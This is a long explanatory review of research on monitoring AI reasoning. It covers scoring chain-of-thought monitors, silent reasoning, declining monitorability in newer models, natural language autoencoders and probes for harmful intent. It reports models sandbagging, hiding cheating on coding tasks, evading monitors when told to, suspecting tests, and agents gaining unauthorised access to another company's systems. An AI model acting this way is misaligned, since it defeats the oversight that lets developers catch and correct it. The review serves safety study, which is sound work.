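The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The score is more informative than accuracy when misbehaviour is rare. If a model cheats 1% of the time, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its score is 0 × 1 = 0. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

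Intervention tests are harder to score. Suppose a model chooses option B 20% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one. The hint then explains only about five in seven of the B answers given with it, and the monitor can't fairly be expected to find its influence in the rest. Each question is also run only 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, so a hint that does nothing will still appear, by chance, to have some positive effect on about half of the questions. On those questions, the monitor will seem to miss an influence that never existed.

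Guan and colleagues found a distortion in one of OpenAI's own results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, monitorability seemed to fall late in reinforcement learning. They corrected the distortion by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a question showed a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified. The apparent fall was therefore an artefact, but the test also can't show that monitorability was maintained in those later steps.

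### What the tests found

OpenAI concluded that most of the leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final output. Monitorability was very low, however, in a test of whether models' reasoning revealed that they were trying to please the user.

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, presumably because they gave the monitor more to read. OpenAI also asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done "something sketchy". This helped the monitor, mostly because it could read the model's reasoning about the question. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's reply.

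OpenAI studied the effect of size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A larger model can do more in each forward pass, so it may need to write less. The results mostly fitted this expectation. A developer could run a smaller model with more written reasoning instead of a large one with little, and get similar capability with better monitorability. OpenAI calls the drawback of this choice a monitorability tax. But it trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

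Reinforcement learning didn't seem to reduce monitorability, which rose at first and then changed little over two large training runs. But two runs aren't many, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model does without a chain of thought, and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains (controllability). A model that is good at both needs to write out less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

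One thing that improves performance without a chain of thought is lower perplexity in the base model, the version that has learned only to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

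The connection makes sense because ordinary text often gives a result without the working. To predict the last number in "the bills came to £36 and £59, so we paid £95", a model has to do the sum in its activations. So getting better at prediction partly means getting better at silent reasoning.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better silent reasoning, and called on all leading developers to publish the figures for their models. The correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity causes better silent reasoning, because lower perplexity often comes from more layers, parameters or data, any of which might improve silent reasoning directly. But whatever the cause, a developer who improves models in the usual ways will probably get both effects.

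This matters for the dispute over looped models. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, and developers could agree not to use a particular architecture. They would find it harder to agree to stop improving prediction, because that is the purpose of pretraining.

The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that no model it tested scored above 15.4% on controllability, and that scores fell with more training after pretraining and more time to reason. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Both results may be right if the effect depends on the kind and amount of training, but the earlier one now seems a weak reason for optimism.

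Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. They acknowledge that their two measures are imperfect. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its text may have no reason to. Both measures assess what a model can do, whereas the tests from 2025 mostly assess what it does.

### How monitorable GPT-6 Astra is

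The two kinds of measure agree for Astra. OpenAI found it less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. OpenAI thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which is roughly what we would expect from the argument from necessity.

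Astra may be harder to monitor partly because it writes less. OpenAI told reporters that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, and that this was unintentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). But this can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes monitorability as significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

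Gizmodo reported that Korbak, who was working at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the fall to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. His explanation fits the findings on perplexity, but outsiders can't easily check it while OpenAI keeps the architecture secret. Korbak also wrote that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now".

OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading chains of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

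The decline seems to affect more than one model. In testing leading models before their release, AISI has tracked the properties that make them monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues think developers should train models to be monitorable, instead of just trying not to damage a property that appeared by luck. Their method rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $n$ chains, each followed by an output. A chain $z$ followed by output $o$ then earns

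$$r = \frac{1}{|o|}\left[\ln p(o \mid x, z) - \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would reveal nothing about the answer that the prompt didn't.

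The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to fool one. The training also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, and it penalises the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain. This penalty discourages a private code, because giving existing words new meanings would change the outputs that follow them.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which lowered its score on the science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

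A harder test used a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. In the table, "caught" is the share of cheating that a monitor detected, and the last column is the score calculated from the average rates using OpenAI's method.

| | Tasks with cheating | Caught | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
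| After training, without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| After training, with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the penalty has the higher score, but it flagged a fifth of the honest solutions and solved only 20.7% of the tasks properly, against 48.6% for the version with the penalty. Even the better version left more than 60% of the remaining cheating undetected. Much of the benefit came from the model cheating far less often, not from it being more open about cheating.

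A chain of thought can also predict the output perfectly without explaining it, for example if it contains only "I'll answer C". The method raised coverage scores, so it seems to have done more than make the output predictable. But an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), showed that information about the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may fail to extract it. Anwar and colleagues also accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

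### A duty to keep AI scrutable

Training for monitorability costs money and may make models somewhat less capable, so developers in a close race might not do it voluntarily. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers publish monitorability scores and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. They suggested, for instance, going back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training. OpenAI publishes such results, but it released Astra despite them.

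O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI systems harder to scrutinise. They start from a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like this, investigators want to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly broke them. Either could lead to the same commands, so a record of the agent's actions may not show which happened, but its chain of thought might.

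A law requiring readable reasoning would need a standard that developers can't meet just by making the text look good. Otherwise, the easiest way to comply might be to train models to write reassuring chains of thought, which would make the reasoning less informative. Korbak and colleagues declined even to recommend that developers show chains of thought to users, because public embarrassment could also push developers to train models this way. Requiring a minimum score on tests of what monitors can detect would make the law harder to satisfy with reassuring text, but regulators would need better tests than the current ones, which cover a limited range of behaviour and may not reflect how models act in real use.

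## What can be learned from translating the vectors

Information missing from a chain of thought may still be in the model's activations, and several groups have tried to put those activations into words. Their results are easy to overrate because people tend to confuse three claims: that someone can decode a piece of information from an activation, that the model uses this information, and that an English sentence can express it.

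Whether information can be decoded from an activation, whether the model depends on it, and whether English has a name for it are separate questions. When a model reads a hotel review, for example, a researcher might be able to decode the number of commas from an activation even though nothing later in the model depends on it. The model might also depend on a blend of tone and topic that English has no name for.

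### Labels that a probe can memorise

Some probes succeed because they learn the task themselves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Its probes labelled each word's part of speech using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, the paper introduced a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might have label 17 in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word.

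| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Both probes do about equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that this control task may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label.

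Even an ideal control couldn't show that the model uses the information, because training a probe doesn't involve the model's later layers. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested how features affect the output of GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one name. Removing such a feature made the model less likely to give that name, but with fifteen of them removed at once, it still completed 98% of the prompts correctly. The model used these features but didn't depend on them, perhaps because other parts of the activation carried the same information. The most selective features also tended to have less effect on the output.

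### From "Greg is a nurse" to beliefs and goals

A probe that detects "nurse" can't show who the nurse is. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) addresses this by building on the earlier work on binding. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", its method first uses probes to find names and occupations at individual tokens. It then pairs them using a part of the activation space in which "Greg" lies close to "nurse" but not to "physicist". This recovers the propositions WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

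The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked when the facts were rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. They also stayed accurate in three situations where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained text meant to hijack the model, when the model had a planted backdoor, and when gender bias affected its answers. This suggests a model can represent the facts correctly and still answer wrongly, which would make the probes useful for monitoring. In these situations, the correct information could be decoded from the model but did not determine its answer.

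The method finds only the kinds of facts its designers chose in advance. Also, perhaps no single vector contains the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on stories in which objects move between seven boxes, and found that Llama-3.1-70B does not keep the contents of all the boxes in the activation at the last token.

A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show which proposition the model represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers points out that a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete list of propositions would leave out the model's attitude to each one. A model that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Philosophers call belief, desire and similar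 states propositional attitudes, and Chalmers argues that researchers should try to read them off directly. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

Nobody is close to producing such a log. Propositional probes recover "Greg is a nurse" but not whether the model believes it, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or has only registered that a character in a novel said it. Chalmers notes that existing work has mostly looked at belief and knowledge, whereas for safety we would want to know about goals at least as much. A log based on activations would also miss many beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes judgements active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its parameters. A model's belief that Paris is the capital of France might leave no trace in its activations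 while it is working on a Sudoku.

Another question is whether language models have beliefs at all. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* treats this as largely an empirical matter. Chalmers tries to avoid the question by using a broader notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind. Even a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, because it represents the current temperature and aims at another one.

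### How a natural language autoencoder works

Probes can only detect what their designers thought to label. LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, instead trains a reader, a language model that answers free-form questions about an activation. The researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer. For example, they might instruct a model to bring quantum mechanics into a conversation, save an activation from that conversation, and train the reader to predict from it what the model will talk about. Karvonen and colleagues call such readers activation oracles, and found that first training them to reconstruct text from activations improves their answers.

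These readers depend on examples with known answers, and a question can itself suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some of these readers and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the readers' scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one reader gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

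Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, need neither questions nor known answers. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers save an activation $h$ from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with $h$ in place of one token's input vector. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
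3. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one $h$ came from. It reads the description, without seeing $h$, and produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
4. The smaller the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, the better the description.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a deep layer as input. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude saw only snippets of text, and listed what a language model would probably be using at the end of each snippet to predict the next words. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

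Reinforcement learning then improved both copies together. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and each description earned the reward

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Meanwhile, the reconstructor learned to use the descriptions better. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned in the warm start. The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable.

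To measure how well an NLA does overall, researchers use the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.18, which average 0.13. The FVE is 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74. The FVE would be 0 if every reconstruction were the average activation, and 1 if every reconstruction were perfect.

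The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose, so readability depends on how the training starts.

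### Editing a description

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit a description and test how the change affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, much as the earlier circuit in Haiku would suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to Opus's activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common as the new rhyme. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat".

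Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting vector, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something that the choice depended on. However, the model's original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and it didn't appear at all in the public version of Opus.

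The descriptions also contain many false claims. One description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. On ordinary text, about 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Accuracy didn't improve much with training. False claims were usually related to the text, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and use other methods to check what they find.

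NLAs used this way have produced some good leads. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a separate test, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motivation trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

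A description that mentions no suspicion is much weaker evidence than one that does. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion less often than the model's own text did, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Even descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about being tested often didn't reflect the remark.

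### Finding a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training rewards the wrong thing, because a description must identify an activation to let someone rebuild it, but doesn't have to explain what the activation does. They imagine a description in two parts. The first lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second interprets it as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the interpretation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words happened to change the reconstructed vector.

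An extreme case makes the problem clearer. Anyone with the model can run it on "Rome is the capital of" and get exactly the activation at "of". The prompt itself would therefore be a perfect description by this measure, but it would reveal nothing about what the model had computed. Researchers have also given an NLA for a small Qwen model a warm start made of deliberately false descriptions. It ended up with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary one, although fewer than 1% of its claims were true. (The ordinary one managed only 7.6%.)

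Šekrst and Geld accept that Anthropic's researchers don't treat reconstruction as proof and that they check their findings in other ways. But they worry that such checks are least available where NLAs would be most useful. Researchers can test a claim about a rhyme by looking at the next line, but nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of suspicion became less common when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only registered how artificial a prompt looked would change in the same way.

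The best reply is that NLAs let researchers test claims about what a state does. If a description includes the claim that the model expects a reward for even numbers, researchers can edit the claim, turn the edit into a vector and see whether the model behaves accordingly. Šekrst and Geld respond that the evidence then comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, but researchers can distrust the score and still use NLAs. Šekrst and Geld recommend much the same test. They would mark a claim as unverified unless editing it changes the reconstruction, and otherwise try the new vector on the model.

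There is also good evidence that the descriptions track what is in a vector. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations for different words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the description named the expected answer (here "queen") in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. In analogies where the activation for the third word (here "woman") never produced the answer on its own, the combined vector still did so 77% to 82% of the time. The researchers had made these vectors by arithmetic, so the verbalizer can't simply have been recognising activations from its training. But this shows only that the descriptions identify a vector's contents, which Šekrst and Geld don't dispute.

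Evidence on explanation is weaker. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks that resemble real audits. In one, Qwen had to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. NLAs can therefore bring out information that a model has but doesn't report when asked.

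A harder test was to explain why Qwen had made a mistake. Qwen was given thirty questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to check whether it had caused the mistake. Another model, the judge, then had to decide from the NLA's description whether the square was the cause. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training but not after that. Even the early improvement is hard to interpret, because the judge was also given 48 other descriptions labelled with the right verdict, and it could have learned to spot words that matched a verdict without explaining the mistake. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's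 behaviour.

One of their results supports Šekrst and Geld quite directly. Reconstruction kept improving during training, but the descriptions became less useful for guessing a book's period or identifying how Qwen had solved a maths problem. The reward seems to have favoured details that helped rebuild the vector over details that an auditor would want. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims reduced the number of false ones, but when the researchers used that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

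### Quine and the rabbit

Even if a description passed every test by intervention, rival descriptions might pass the same tests. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits equally well, because a rabbit and its parts always appear together. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but that requires a translation of "same". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate the speaker's word as "part of the same animal" instead, and all the answers will still fit. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

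Some disputes about what activations mean resemble Quine's translation problem but are easier to settle. For example, a very realistic prompt that openly announces a test can help distinguish "the model believes this is a test" from "the prompt looks artificial", because only the first should apply. Researchers also have more to go on than Quine's linguist. Chalmers compares two versions of working out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while David Lewis's knows all the physical facts. Researchers who can inspect and rerun a model are in roughly the position of Lewis's interpreter, though Quine would have answered that even all the physical facts don't determine a single correct translation.

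A translation may not have to settle such questions to be useful. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein studied programs that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. They proposed that a vector and a sentence mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Suppose two cars approach a junction, and one sends a vector after which the other gives an 80% probability to a left turn and 20% to going straight on. "I'm turning left" would give 90% and 10%, and "I'm at the junction" 50% and 50%. Using the KL divergence to measure the mismatch in beliefs, the first sentence is off by

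$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.06 \text{ bits}$$

and the second by about 0.28 bits. "I'm turning left" is therefore the better translation, though it makes the turn sound more certain than the vector does.

An advantage of this criterion over reconstruction is that words can't take on meanings only the programs share. Andreas and colleagues worked out what a sentence conveys from how people use it, whereas an NLA's reconstructor is trained with the verbalizer and can adapt to unusual ways the verbalizer uses words. The criterion also makes Quine's problem fairly harmless, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would lead a listener to expect the same things. It is harder to apply inside a single model, where only the later layers can fill the listener's role and nobody knows how to compare their "beliefs" with a person's.

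### Contents without a short English name

Some activations may have no good translation of a reasonable length. A 500-token description can carry at most about 8,500 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 65,536, so most possible vectors can't be described exactly in 500 tokens. Descriptions may still capture everything important, because a model may never produce most of those vectors, and much of what a vector contains may not affect the output. The 20% to 40% of the variance that Anthropic's NLAs leave unexplained could be mostly irrelevant, or it could include information an auditor needs.

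Sometimes a method misses a concept only because it looks for single words. The logit lens and similar methods return tokens, so they might show "black" when the model is representing a black hole. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, used such tokens as the first words of longer phrases. They had the model complete each phrase, derived a vector for it, and compared that vector with the activation. On 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it, the right phrase ranked in the top ten 36.6% or 54.5% of the time on average, depending on which lens they started from. When they added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, it ranked in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time. The main difficulty was therefore generating the right phrase rather than recognising it. But if a model had a concept that nobody had ever put into words, this method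 would have no candidate to test.

People have such concepts too. Most of us can recognise a friend's face but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a crowd. A model's equivalent might be a particular mixture of hundreds of weak features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the more worrying example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA would find such a trigger.

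Longer descriptions might capture more, but generating them would take more compute. Anthropic's NLAs already generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens.

### Looking for bad intentions in continuous thoughts

A monitor doesn't always need to translate a model's vectors into words. A probe that could reliably detect when a model was planning something harmful would be useful even if nobody could put the plan into words. It would matter most for models that reason in continuous thoughts, which leave no text to read.

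*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with six continuous thoughts. The training stories described social situations, and each came with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Two artificial tokens, [T] and [O], controlled what the model learned to do. The last column gives the share of moral outputs on 1,000 new stories.

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Output in training | Moral outputs |
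|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| [T] | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| [O] | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The important case is prompts with only [T], where the model should reason immorally but behave well. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only [O], then tested them on prompts with only [T] and prompts with neither. Both kinds of test prompt produced almost equally moral outputs, so a probe that only predicted the output would fail to tell them apart. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first thought and fell steadily to 58.3% at the sixth, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model forms a harmful plan early and then suppresses it, so monitors should focus on the first few thoughts.

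However, a simpler explanation is that the probe merely detected traces of [T], which the design doesn't rule out, although it does rule out a probe that detects [O]. In both training and testing, the prompts that were supposed to involve immoral reasoning contained [T] and the others did not, so a probe that detected [T] would also pass the test. Its accuracy would fall in the same way if the traces faded from one thought to the next. A better test would train the model with several tokens that lead to immoral reasoning, along with harmless ones, and then try the probe on tokens not used to train the probe. It would also replace the early thoughts with ones from a harmless prompt, to check whether the harmful output depends on the original thoughts.
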